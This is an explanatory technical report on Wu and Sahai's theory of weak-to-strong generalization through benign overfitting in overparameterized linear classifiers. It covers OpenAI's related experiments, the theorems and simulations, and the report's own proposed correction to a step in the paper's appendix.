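# Wu and Sahai's theory of weak-to-strong generalization through benign overfitting

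## Weak teachers, strong students and benign overfitting

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong machine-learning model, trained only on labels from a weaker model, becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The weak model is the teacher and the strong one is the student, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, David X. Wu and Anant Sahai (2025) proved two results about this effect in an idealized linear model, in the limit as the amounts of data and the number of features grow together. With enough pseudolabels (labels that the teacher assigned, which may be wrong), the student becomes almost perfectly accurate on new data, even though the teacher does barely better than a coin flip. With too few pseudolabels, the student also ends up guessing.

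Wu and Sahai work in the electrical engineering and computer science department at UC Berkeley. They posted the paper on 6 October 2024, revised it in January 2025 and published it at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The work was supported by a Superalignment grant from OpenAI, which uses "superalignment" to mean the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The paper idealizes an experiment that OpenAI's Superalignment team published ten months before the paper was first posted.

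### The experiment behind the theory

In 2023 the standard way to make a language model behave well was to have people rate its outputs and to reinforce the ones they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check. Nobody could study that situation directly, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

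The experiment compares three training runs. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model on true labels (fine-tuning means continuing the training of an already trained model on a particular task). That model, the teacher, then labeled a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tuned the large model on those labels alone. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling: roughly, what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

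PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

They ran the comparison on 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model must find the best move, and on reward modeling, where it must predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human preferred. The models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. (The "GPT-2-level" teacher in the headline results is a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself.)

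Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from the GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and larger students tended to recover more. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a fixed teacher, it fell as the student grew. Results were worst in reward modeling, where the PGR was roughly 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. This is awkward because reward modeling is the task closest to how companies align their models.

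Burns and colleagues improved on these figures. Their most effective change on the language tasks was to add an auxiliary confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

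Wu and Sahai write in their introduction that GPT-4 recovered most of the performance in the experiment. The word "most" comes from OpenAI's announcement, which described eliciting "most of GPT‑4's capabilities". It is fair for the language tasks with the confidence loss but too generous for plain training, which is what the theory models, since Wu and Sahai's student simply fits the labels it receives. The relevant comparison for their theorem is therefore the plain-training result, a recovery of about half on language tasks and much less on reward modeling.

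### Why the student should have copied its teacher

Any recovery is surprising because the plain training objective rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, right or wrong, and a large model should be able to reproduce a small one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

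They also found that their students did some of this copying. On new inputs, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student agreed on every correct answer, the two would share mistakes on at least 10% of all inputs. The copying also grew during training. Where the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment, which is cheating because it requires true labels, added about 15 percentage points of PGR on language tasks and about 5 on reward modeling.

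Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to imitate them. Burns and colleagues favored the explanation that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to bring out an ability it already has. They warned that their setup may overstate how well weak-to-strong generalization would work with future models. Those models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, errors included, whereas GPT-4 had no special training in imitating small models. GPT-4's training text also contained many human-level answers to questions like the ones in the test.

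The intuition that the student "already knows the task" is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the mechanism. Wu and Sahai's student can represent everything the teacher can, including its mistakes, so the explanation can't be that the student smooths over errors it is unable to express. The student also fits every pseudolabel exactly, so it agrees with the teacher on all its training examples. If it still does well on new inputs, the errors it copied in training must somehow not carry over to them. Statisticians had been studying this kind of phenomenon since about 2019, under the name of benign overfitting.

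### Fitting every label exactly

The simplest model that shows the phenomenon is a linear classifier. Each input is a vector x of d numbers, called features. The classifier has a vector f of weights, one for each feature, which are learned in training. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

To fit n training examples exactly, the model's d weights must satisfy n equations, one for each example. When d is smaller than n, there is usually no solution. When d is larger than n, the overparameterized case, there are generally infinitely many solutions for any labels, including random ones.

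Something therefore has to pick one solution out of the many, and the standard choice is minimum-norm interpolation (MNI), which takes the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean length. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, and the solution is

f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Here XXᵀ is the n-by-n table of inner products between training inputs. If the only training example has features (2, 1) and label +1, any weights with 2f₁ + f₂ = 1 fit it. The table XXᵀ is then the number 5, so MNI returns f = (0.4, 0.2). The first feature contributes 0.8 of the output and the second 0.2, in proportion to the squares of the features. MNI therefore relies more on large features, and much of what follows results from this.

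The choice of MNI is not entirely arbitrary, because ordinary training arrives at it without an explicit preference for small weights. Shamir (2022) explains in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* that when gradient-based training starts from zero, it only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and the only exact fit of this form is the minimum-norm one.

### Where the wrong labels go

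Deep networks can fit noisy training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and still predict well, although textbooks long treated such a fit as the standard example of failure. As Shamir describes it, this overfitting is benign when a model fits its training data perfectly and performs close to the best achievable level on new data, where no model of its kind could be perfect.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when overfitting is benign for MNI in regression, where the labels are real numbers. MNI fits the noise in the labels, but this does little harm if the data have very many low-variance directions across which the noise can spread. Up to constants, noise adds an error of k/n + n/R, where n is the sample size, k is the number of high-variance directions and R is the effective number of low-variance directions. For this error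 to be small, n must be much larger than k and much smaller than R.

A numerical example shows how MNI can memorize a wrong label with little effect on other inputs. Suppose there are 100 training examples, one important feature with variance 1,000 that determines the true label, and a million unimportant features with variance 1. Across the unimportant features, every input has a squared length of about a million, but the inner product of two different inputs is only about a thousand in size because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Now suppose one training label is +1 when it should be −1, an error of 2. To fit it, MNI adds roughly two millionths of that example's feature vector to the weights. This changes the output on the mislabeled example by two millionths of a million, or 2, as required. On a new input, the change through the unimportant features is only about two millionths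 of a thousand, or 0.002.

The million unimportant features that make wrong labels harmless also absorb the true signal, which can make correct labels useless. The important feature is common to all 100 examples, so its strength in the fit is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, against a million for the rest, and it accounts for about 9% of the total. On new data, the model's output follows the true feature at about 9% of its proper size, because the rest of the signal has gone into the weights on the unimportant features. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes this as the signal "bleeding out" across too many features.

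### Classification can succeed where regression fails

For regression, 9% of the signal is a disaster. Whether it is one for classification is the question that Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, took up; Sahai was among them. They split a trained model's output into two parts. Survival is the size of the true signal that remains in the output, as a fraction of its proper size, and contamination is the typical size of everything else. If a single feature fixes the truth and the features are Gaussian, the errors on new data are

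regression error = (1 − survival)² + contamination²

classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(survival / contamination)

Regression needs survival near 1 and contamination near 0. Classification needs only a large ratio, because shrinking the whole output leaves its sign alone.

In the example above, survival is about 0.09, so the model has lost more than nine tenths of its signal. Contamination is about 0.009, because each of the 100 labels leaves a trace of about 0.0009 on a new input, and the traces have random signs, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. The regression error is then 0.83, compared with 1 for a model that always answers zero. But survival is 10 times contamination, so the classification error is only about 3%. These figures assume that training used the real-valued labels. Replacing them with +1s and −1s multiplies survival by a further factor of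 about 0.8 and raises the classification error to only about 4%.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the gap between classification and regression is general. They used a feature model with two levels of variance, which Wu and Sahai later adopted. In this model, both tasks succeed when the important features stand out strongly, and both fail when those features hardly stand out. In a range between these cases, the classification error goes to zero while regression does no better than always predicting zero. They also showed that with enough overparameterization, the support vector machine, a standard classification method, returns the same weights as MNI, so the result does not depend on an unusual training procedure.

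Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, extended the analysis to problems in which the number of classes grows with the data. (The current text dates from March 2025, but the project is older than their weak-to-strong paper.) They found the exact boundary between settings where the error rate tends to 0 and settings where it tends to 1. They look for the same kind of sharp boundary in the weak-to-strong theorem.

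It is less clear how well the theory applies outside these models. Shamir shows that benign overfitting in regression generally disappears when the truth is not a linear function of the features, though it is much more robust in classification. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, found that strengthening the one important direction can make regression catastrophically worse before improving it. More encouragingly, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that students trained on weak labels can also overfit benignly in a nonlinear network, or harmfully if there are too few weak labels.

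This theory already covered wrong labels before it was applied to weak teachers. Muthukumar and colleagues show that if a fixed fraction ν of the labels is flipped at random, survival is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. With 45% of labels wrong, that factor is 0.1, which is small but positive, so the classifier still gets the sign right given enough data. Unlike random flips, a weak teacher's mistakes depend on the input. They follow from the teacher's weights on features that the student also has, so the student could learn them as a pattern. The error rate of Wu and Sahai's teacher also approaches one half as the problem grows, so 1 − 2ν shrinks toward zero and the earlier theorem no longer applies.

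## The model and the theorem

The teacher's mistakes follow from its features, so a theory of how the student handles those mistakes has to specify both models' features and how they are related. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* assumes that pretraining has already happened. The features are an idealized version of what a pretrained model computes from a data point, and the teacher and student compute different features from the same point. Fine-tuning means fitting a linear classifier to those features. This is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning barely changes a network's internal weights, or when researchers train only a linear classifier on a network's internal activations.

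### Two levels of variance

All the features are Gaussian: each follows a bell curve centered on zero, and with a suitable choice of axes they are independent of one another. Variance is then the only thing that distinguishes one feature from another. The bi-level ensemble, which Muthukumar and colleagues introduced, allows just two levels of it. Everything scales with n, the number of clean labels that the teacher receives:

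- number of features: d = n^p
- number of favored directions: s = n^r
- share of the total variance that the favored directions hold: a = n^(−q)

Each favored direction has variance ad/s and each of the others has variance (1 − a)d/(d − s). The variances add up to d. In a large problem the unfavored variance is close to 1, and the favored variance is n^(p−q−r).

The exponents must satisfy p > 1, so that there are more features than clean labels, and 0 ≤ r < 1, so that there are fewer favored directions than clean labels. They must also satisfy 0 < q < p − r, so that favored directions have higher variance than unfavored ones. For example, with n = 10,000, p = 2.2, q = 0.9 and r = 0.8, there are about 631 million features. About 1,585 of them are favored, with variance 100 each, and together they account for 0.025% of the total variance.

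Raising q shrinks the favored directions' share of the variance, and raising r divides that share among more directions. Either change makes each favored direction stand out less, which makes learning harder. Raising p adds unfavored features, which absorb signal, but it also increases the total variance. Because q fixes the favored directions' share of that total, the variance of each favored direction rises too. This second effect is stronger, so in this model raising p with q and r unchanged makes the problem easier.

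Nobody tells the classifier which directions are favored. It benefits from them only because minimum-norm interpolation (MNI) relies more on large features.

### How the two models' features are related

Under the one-sparse assumption, the true label is the sign of a single favored feature, x₁. In the bi-level ensemble, this also covers any direction made up only of favored features, because all favored directions have the same variance and any of them can serve as the first axis. The assumption does exclude labels that depend partly on unfavored features. Wu and Sahai argue, with a heuristic calculation, that a condition of this kind is necessary for the student's error to go to zero. In practice, the true direction rarely lines up this well with the directions of high variance. In that case, they expect the error to move between two intermediate levels.

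The subset ensemble specifies how the teacher's features relate to the student's. Both have bi-level features, with exponents (p, q, r) for the student and (p_weak, q_weak, r_weak) for the teacher. The teacher's favored features are some of the student's favored features multiplied by one constant, and its unfavored features are some of the student's unfavored features multiplied by another. The feature that determines the truth is among the favored ones for both models, but in the cases of interest it stands out less for the teacher than for the student.

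This arrangement lets the student imitate the teacher exactly. Suppose one of the teacher's features is always 0.2 times the student's version, and the teacher gives it a weight of 3. The student can give its own version a weight of 0.6 and get the same contribution on every input. If it does this for every feature the teacher has and gives its remaining features zero weight, the two models agree everywhere, including on the teacher's mistakes. Wu and Sahai designed the setup this way to exclude the easier case of a student that cannot express its teacher's errors.

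### The training procedure and its goals

Training has three steps:

1. The teacher receives n data points with clean labels and fits them exactly by MNI, using its own features.
2. The teacher labels m = n^u new points, where u > 1, by taking the sign of its output on each.
3. The student fits these m pseudolabels exactly by MNI, using its own features for the same points.

The student receives only the signs of the teacher's numerical outputs as labels, never clean labels. Wu and Sahai note that using the outputs themselves would change only constant factors in the binary problem.

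Wu and Sahai set three requirements for weak-to-strong generalization in this model. The student's error on new data must go to 0 as n grows, the student must be able to represent the teacher, and the teacher's error must go to 1/2. The last requirement makes the teacher much weaker than those in OpenAI's experiments, which were mediocre but clearly better than chance.

Two optional requirements rule out simpler ways of getting a good student. First, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which unlabeled data vary most, should fail to recover the favored directions from all n + m points. If PCA could recover them, the student's inputs would reveal much of the structure without the teacher. Second, the student should fail when it trains directly on the n clean labels. Otherwise there would be little reason to use a teacher, since one could give the clean labels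 to the student instead.

### What the theorem states

One quantity, computed separately for each model, does most of the work:

τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r)

The exponent τ measures how well a model would do with n clean labels. Up to constants, n^τ is n times the square of the favored variance, divided by the number of features. More labels and stronger favoring raise n^τ, while more features lower it because they absorb the signal.

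Theorem 3.1 covers clean labels. For a binary problem with q + r > 1, it gives the error as 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(n^τ), up to a constant factor inside the arctangent. The error therefore goes to 0 if τ is positive and to 1/2 if τ is negative. With n^t classes, the error goes to 0 if t is below the smaller of 1 − r and τ. If t is above that threshold, the model does no better, up to constants, than picking a class at random. This last result sharpens the failure rate in the earlier multiclass paper by Wu and Sahai.

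Theorem 3.2 is the result about weak labels. As printed, it puts the student's error at

- 0 in the limit, if u > q_weak + r_weak − min{1 − r, τ_strong}
- 1/2 in the limit, if u < q_weak + r_weak − min{1 − r, τ_strong}

Here τ_strong is the student's τ. The student needs a minimum number of pseudolabels, and its accuracy jumps from chance to almost perfect as the exponent u crosses that threshold. The sum q_weak + r_weak is larger when the true feature stands out less for the teacher, so the student then needs more pseudolabels. The subtracted term measures how good the student's features are. It is the smaller of two numbers because either of two kinds of interference can hide the signal. Interference from the other favored features determines 1 − r, and interference from the many unfavored features determines τ_strong.

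Oddly, p_weak does not appear in this condition. The number of features the teacher has affects how accurate its labels are, so one would expect it to affect how many labels the student needs.

Theorem 3.3 also requires the teacher to be near chance, which means τ_weak < 0. In the subset ensemble, the student can always represent the teacher, so all three requirements hold whenever u is above the threshold and τ_weak is negative.

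Besides the assumptions about the features, three side conditions apply.

- **q_weak + r_weak > 1.** The true feature stands out so little for the teacher that, with n examples, most of its signal bleeds into the unfavored features. Regression would fail here, and only classification has a chance.
- **q + r > u.** The same holds for the student, even with all m of its examples. Since q + r is always less than p, this also means that the student has more features than pseudolabels and can fit them all.
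- **u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_weak − r_weak)/2.** There must not be too many pseudolabels.

Wu and Sahai focus on the range set by the first two conditions because an earlier theorem by Muthukumar and colleagues implies that binary classification in this feature model is trivial elsewhere. They impose the explicit upper limit on u for technical reasons and believe it is essentially tight. This limit excludes no case in which the student would succeed, because it follows algebraically from the success condition and q + r > u. The effective upper limit on u for a successful student is therefore q + r. When u is far above q + r, so that pseudolabels greatly outnumber features, Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher, as Burns and colleagues argued it would with unlimited data.

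Between the threshold and the ceiling there has to be some room. Wu and Sahai give the condition for this as

p + 1 − (q + r + q_weak + r_weak) > 0

This is sufficient when τ_strong is the smaller of the two terms in the minimum. When 1 − r is smaller, q_weak + r_weak < 1 + q must also hold. If teacher and student have the same exponents, the left-hand side of the condition equals τ_weak, which is negative for a teacher near chance. A model near chance therefore cannot become accurate by training on its own labels, so the result requires the student to have better features than the teacher.

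### How many weak labels replace clean ones

One of the paper's diagrams shows success and failure as p and u vary, for a teacher with exponents (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) and a student with q = 0.9 and r = 0.8. At p = 2.2, this is the student from the earlier example, with 631 million features. When n = 10,000, the true feature has variance 100 for this student and about 2.5 for the teacher.

Both models have τ = −0.2, so each would end up guessing if it trained on n clean labels. For pseudolabels, the threshold is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.5 and the ceiling is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Since u = 1.6 lies between them, in the limit the teacher guesses but a student trained on its labels becomes almost perfect. The optional requirements also hold. The student fails on n clean labels because τ_strong is negative, and PCA fails whenever q + r > u.

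By Theorem 3.1, the student would also succeed if trained on n^u clean labels with u > 2(q + r) − p, which is 1.2 in the example. The threshold for weak labels, 1.5, is higher by 0.3, which equals q_weak + r_weak − 1. The gap is given by this formula whenever τ_strong is the smaller term in the minimum, and it is wider when 1 − r is the smaller term. So whenever the student succeeds on weak labels, it would also have succeeded on the same number of clean ones.

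For n = 10,000, the two thresholds correspond to about 63,000 clean labels and a million weak labels, a ratio of 16 that grows slowly with n. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the theorem concerns growth rates and drops constant factors. It doesn't establish that a million weak labels would be enough at this n.

### Simulations with fifty clean labels

Wu and Sahai checked the theory by training these linear models on artificial Gaussian data. They gave the teacher n = 50 clean labels and tried five equally spaced values of u from 1 to 1.3, which gives 50 to about 160 pseudolabels. In each setting they trained 8 teachers and 16 students per teacher, and measured accuracy on 100 new points. For comparison, they trained the student on m clean labels.

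The main text presents two settings with the same teacher. The teacher's exponents, (1.4, 0.9, 0.5), give its favored features a variance of about 1, the same as the rest, so its accuracy is close to chance. The student's favored features have a variance of about 24 in the setting where the theory predicts success and about 1.5 in the setting where it predicts failure. The student's accuracy rose with the number of pseudolabels, and Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicted whether weak-to-strong generalization would occur. The student trained on clean labels was always the most accurate.

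None of the runs showed a sharp jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. This is not evidence against the theorem, which concerns the limit of large n. At n = 50, powers of n are hard to distinguish (n^0.1 is about 1.5), which also makes the simulations a weak test of the exact threshold. In the setting with predicted success, the threshold is u = 1 and the ceiling is u = 1.2, so the largest values of u tested fall outside the theorem. Some of the additional plots in the appendix have unreliable labels. One marked as a predicted failure has exponents for which Theorem 3.2 predicts success at every u tested, and two others have identical exponents, but one is marked as a success and the other as a failure. The simulations give stronger support to the general trend, that better student features and more pseudolabels help, than to the formula.

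Wu and Sahai also obtained a result that the theorem does not cover, using a cruder training method in which the classifier averages the training inputs that carry a given label. This resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, long before descent reaches MNI. Averaging did significantly better than MNI at this small scale, so overfitting can reduce accuracy in a problem of finite size even if it is harmless in the limit. The result fits the early peak in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in language models.

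## Why the true signal survives training on near-random labels

The ratio of survival to contamination determines the student's accuracy, through the same arctangent formula as for clean labels. A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53% and a ratio of 1 gives 75%. To prove Theorem 3.2, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* therefore has to show that this ratio grows without limit on one side of the threshold and shrinks to zero on the other.

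### What the teacher passes on

It helps to divide every feature by its standard deviation, so that each has variance 1. The teacher's features are rescaled copies of some of the student's, so after this step the two models work with the same variables.

A pseudolabel is the sign of a weighted sum of these standardized features. Only the direction of the weights matters, because multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the sign. We write this direction as a unit vector w. Its component along the true feature, w₁, is 1 if the teacher is always right and 0 if its labels are independent of the true labels. When w₁ is small, it is nearly equal to the teacher's ratio of survival to contamination. A teacher with w₁ = 0.126, for example, is right 54% of the time.

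For a teacher near chance, w₁ shrinks toward zero as n grows, but only as a power of n. The rest of w, which produces the teacher's mistakes, lies almost entirely along unfavored features, with a little along the other favored ones.

### How the student adds up the labels

The student's weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where X contains its m training inputs and y contains their pseudolabels. When q + r > u, the favored features are too weak to have much effect on XXᵀ, which is then close to d times the identity matrix. The weights are therefore roughly 1/d times the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its pseudolabel.

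Each example contributes to this sum its label times the true feature's value, a product that averages about 0.8w₁. Over m examples the contributions add up to about 0.8w₁m, while the random fluctuations around that total grow only like √m. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore of order w₁√m, compared with √m for clean labels. Matching the ratio for clean labels takes about 1/w₁² times as many weak labels, which is about 63 times as many when w₁ = 0.126.

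At a minimum, then, w₁ must be much larger than 1/√m. Wu and Sahai describe this as the teacher having to beat the small edge that random guesses can get by luck. It isn't enough, though, because the student has many other features and each of them picks up a fluctuation of its own. MNI also multiplies each feature's contribution to the output by that feature's variance. Ignoring constants, this gives

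- survival: w₁ · n^(u−q−r)
- contamination from the other favored features: n^((u−r)/2−q)
- contamination from the unfavored features: n^((u−p)/2)

These contamination terms account only for random fluctuations. The teacher's mistakes are systematic, so their contribution grows in proportion to m, just as the true signal's does. Since w has a component of nearly 1 along the unfavored features and only w₁ along the true one, one might expect the student to learn the mistakes faster than the truth.

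Because of its feature variances, the student learns its teacher's mistakes mostly through features that hardly affect its predictions. Along the unfavored features, the teacher's pattern contributes about m/d to the student's output. Since m < d, this is less than the random fluctuations already there, which are about √(m/d). The true feature and the other favored features all get a boost of n^(p−q−r), the student's favored variance, but the teacher's component along the other favored features is smaller than w₁ by a factor of n^((1−r_weak)/2).

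Dividing survival by each kind of contamination shows that the student's ratio is the smaller of

w₁ · n^((u−r)/2) and w₁ · n^((u+p)/2−(q+r))

Appendix C gives w₁ as n^((1−q_weak−r_weak)/2), up to logarithmic factors. Then both expressions grow with n exactly when u > q_weak + r_weak − min{1−r, τ_strong}, which is the threshold in Theorem 3.2. Below it, at least one expression shrinks to zero and the student's accuracy approaches chance. The student's gain over a near-chance teacher seems to conflict with a limit that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev et al., 2025) proves for a broad class of models.

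### Labels that depend on every feature

Approximating XXᵀ by a multiple of the identity is the weakest step in this sketch. The signal is tiny, and the labels depend on some of the same features that make up X, so a small error in the approximation might correlate with the labels and swamp the signal.

Earlier proofs for binary classification handled the dependence between the labels and the features by removing the true feature from the data matrix. If the labels depend only on that feature, the remaining features are independent of the labels, and the Sherman–Morrison formula shows how the removal changes the inverse Gram matrix. A weak teacher's labels depend on all of its features, so this method can't be applied directly.

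Wu and Sahai avoid this by rotating the axes. All favored features have the same variance, and so do all unfavored ones, so the axes can rotate freely within each group. After a suitable rotation, w has only three nonzero components: one along the truth, another along a single other favored direction, and the third along a single unfavored direction. They then remove these three directions from the table with the Woodbury formula, which extends Sherman–Morrison to several features at once.

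The remaining table is independent of the labels, so the Hanson–Wright inequality, which limits how far certain sums of products of random variables stray from their average, implies that the true feature's total is close to its expected value. Wu and Sahai had already used the Woodbury formula and a version of this inequality in their multiclass paper. Here they add an analysis of labels that are not one-sparse, including a bound on the error left after the three directions are removed.

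### How slowly the two phases separate

In one example, the student has p = 2, q = 1 and r = 0.4, and the teacher has p_weak = 1.5, q_weak = 1.05 and r_weak = 0.4. With n = 10,000 clean labels, the student has 100 million features, of which about 40 are favored and have a variance of about 250. The teacher has a million features, and its favored features have a variance of only about 1.6.

Here τ_strong is 0.2, so the printed threshold is 1.45 − 0.2 = 1.25. At u = 1.1, below the threshold, the student's ratio is n^(−0.075). At u = 1.35, above it, the ratio is n^0.05. If all constants are set to one, the accuracies are:

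| Clean labels (n) | Teacher | Student, u = 1.1 | Student, u = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 54% | 65% | 82% |
| 10¹² | 50.1% | 54% | 92% |

At n = 10,000, the two students receive about 25,000 and 250,000 pseudolabels, and both are clearly more accurate than their teacher. This includes the student that fails under the theorem, because its accuracy falls back toward 50% only as n grows. The other student improves just as slowly. It needs a ratio of about 32 to reach 99% accuracy, and n^0.05 reaches 32 only when n is around 10³⁰. With exponents this close to the threshold, no realistic dataset would show the jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy.

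The example illustrates the two phases but gives no reason to use a teacher. Since τ_strong is positive, the student would also succeed if trained on the n clean labels, reaching about 88% accuracy at n = 10,000.

### A correction to the threshold

One step in Appendix C of *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* appears to be wrong. The correction below is this report's own calculation. The exponents used so far match the paper's latest posted version, from 31 January 2025.

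The teacher's pseudolabel is the sign of f_weak · x_weak, where f_weak holds the teacher's weights and x_weak its features. Each feature in x_weak is a standardized feature times its standard deviation. To get the direction w among the standardized features, one therefore has to multiply each weight by the corresponding standard deviation and then scale the result to length 1. Appendix C scales f_weak itself, without the standard deviations. This leaves out a factor equal to the square root of the teacher's favored variance. With the factor restored, a teacher near chance has

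w₁ = n^(τ_weak/2), not n^((1−q_weak−r_weak)/2)

The teacher's accuracy provides a check on the corrected value of w₁. Since w₁ is practically the teacher's ratio of survival to contamination, it should match the ratio that the formulas above give for a model trained on n clean labels. For the teacher, that ratio is n^(τ_weak/2), which agrees.

The printed value also gives the wrong limit for good teachers. With exponents (3, 0.8, 0.4), τ_weak is 1.6, so by Theorem 3.1 the teacher becomes almost perfect and w₁ should approach 1. The printed formula instead gives w₁ as n^(−0.1), which goes to zero.

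For a teacher near chance, the corrected condition for success is

u > 1 − τ_weak − min{1−r, τ_strong}

In the example, the threshold falls from 1.25 to 1.2. It always falls by p_weak − q_weak − r_weak, which is positive by the definition of the feature model. Every case that Theorem 3.2 lists as a success is still one, but so are some of the cases it lists as failures. A sharp threshold still separates the two phases. The corrected condition also depends on p_weak, through τ_weak, which the original condition oddly left out.

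Correcting w₁ changes the numbers moderately. With the correction, the student's accuracy at u = 1.1 falls from 68% at n = 10⁴ to 58% at n = 10¹², and at u = 1.35 it rises from 85% to 96%. The correction also lowers the threshold for the student with 631 million features from a million pseudolabels to about 400,000.

The paper's simulations can't distinguish between the two formulas. In both settings shown in the main text, the teacher's favored variance is 1, so the missing factor is also 1.

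The correction matters more for the paper's remark that a model near chance cannot improve by training on its own labels. Suppose teacher and student both have exponents (2, 1.2, 0.4). Then τ is −0.2 for both, and the corrected threshold is 1.4, which is below the ceiling of q + r = 1.6. A model that is near chance after training on n clean labels could therefore label n^1.5 new points, retrain from scratch on them, and become almost perfect as n grows.

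The true signal survives because the first round of training leaves a slight tilt toward the true feature, and the second round multiplies that tilt by the favored variance. There are enough new points for the larger tilt to stand out from the noise. This works only if q + r is below (2p + 1)/3, so a student needs better features than its teacher in some models, but not in all.

Equation (4), the accuracy formula for clean labels in Theorem 3.1, has a separate slip. It puts n^τ_strong inside the arctangent instead of the ratio of survival to contamination, which is n^(min{1−r, τ_strong}/2). Both versions have the same limits, but the printed one overstates how fast the student learns. For the student in the example, it would give 95% accuracy after training on 10,000 clean labels instead of 88%.

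### Why perfect accuracy needs a favored truth

The derivation relies on the one-sparse assumption. Suppose instead that the true direction lies at an angle φ to the favored features, so that the label depends partly on unfavored ones. MNI amplifies the favored part of the true direction far more than the unfavored part, and in the limit the student learns only the favored part. The student's direction stays at an angle φ from the true one, and it gets a fraction φ/π of new inputs wrong. If the favored and unfavored parts each contribute half the variance of the true signal, φ is 45 degrees, and the student's accuracy can rise from 50% to at most 75%. Within the range that the theorem covers, more labels of the same kind don't help, even if they are clean.

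Appendix G of *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* argues for a stricter condition, that nearly all of the truth must lie along one favored feature. Its bound would limit accuracy to about 80% for a label that depends equally on two favored features. That can't be right in the bi-level ensemble, where such a label becomes one-sparse when the axes are rotated. The appendix adds up contamination feature by feature, which counts some of the signal as noise.

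The stricter condition makes more sense when the favored variances differ. If one of the two features has four times the variance of the other, MNI relies too heavily on the higher-variance feature, and the learned direction is 31 degrees from the true one, which gives an error of 17%. Features in real models have many different variances, so some lasting error of this kind is likely in practice.

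### Several labels per example

The binary result extends to multilabel problems, where each example has answers to k yes-or-no questions. Each question has its own true feature among the favored ones. The teacher trains k classifiers and answers all k questions about every new point, and the student trains k classifiers on those answers. This is the binary problem repeated k times. As long as k grows no faster than a power of n, the extra chances of an unlucky draw add only logarithmic factors, so Wu and Sahai obtain the same threshold as before (and the same correction applies). Below the threshold, they prove that the chance of at least one wrong answer does not go to zero. They also sketch an argument that, for a fixed k, the student gets all the answers right with probability about 2^(−k), the same as random guessing.

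In an ordinary multiclass problem, each example has one label, the class whose feature is largest. With k classes of similar size, only about one example in k is a positive example of any given class. Wu and Sahai showed that this sparsity divides survival by k but contamination only by √k, up to logarithmic factors, so the ratio of survival to contamination falls by a factor of √k.

When such a classifier fails, it gets about 1/k of its answers right. The true class has to outscore k − 1 others on noise alone, and these comparisons are correlated because each one involves the true class's score. Wu and Sahai proved a new bound on how likely the largest of many correlated Gaussians is to be unusually small, and used it to show that the true class outscores all the others with probability of order 1/k.

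Multilabels avoid the loss of √k because every example is labeled yes or no for every class. Weak multilabels lose a factor of w₁ instead. So when w₁ is larger than 1/√k, a student trained on a near-chance teacher's multilabels can do better than the same student trained on as many examples with one clean class label each.

For the student with 631 million features, the type of label can decide the outcome. Suppose u is 1.55 and there are n^0.38 classes, or about 33 when n is 10,000. With clean class labels, the ratio is n^(−0.015), so the student fails. With weak multilabels, it is n^0.025 by the printed formula and n^0.075 by the corrected one, so the student succeeds.

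Wu and Sahai prove the multilabel theorem in full but only outline the step from weak multilabels to an accurate multiclass student. They relate the advantage to a common practice in distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where the student receives the teacher's scores for all the classes, not just its top choice. The comparison with clean labels favors the teacher in one respect, because the teacher supplies k answers per example while a clean label names only one class.

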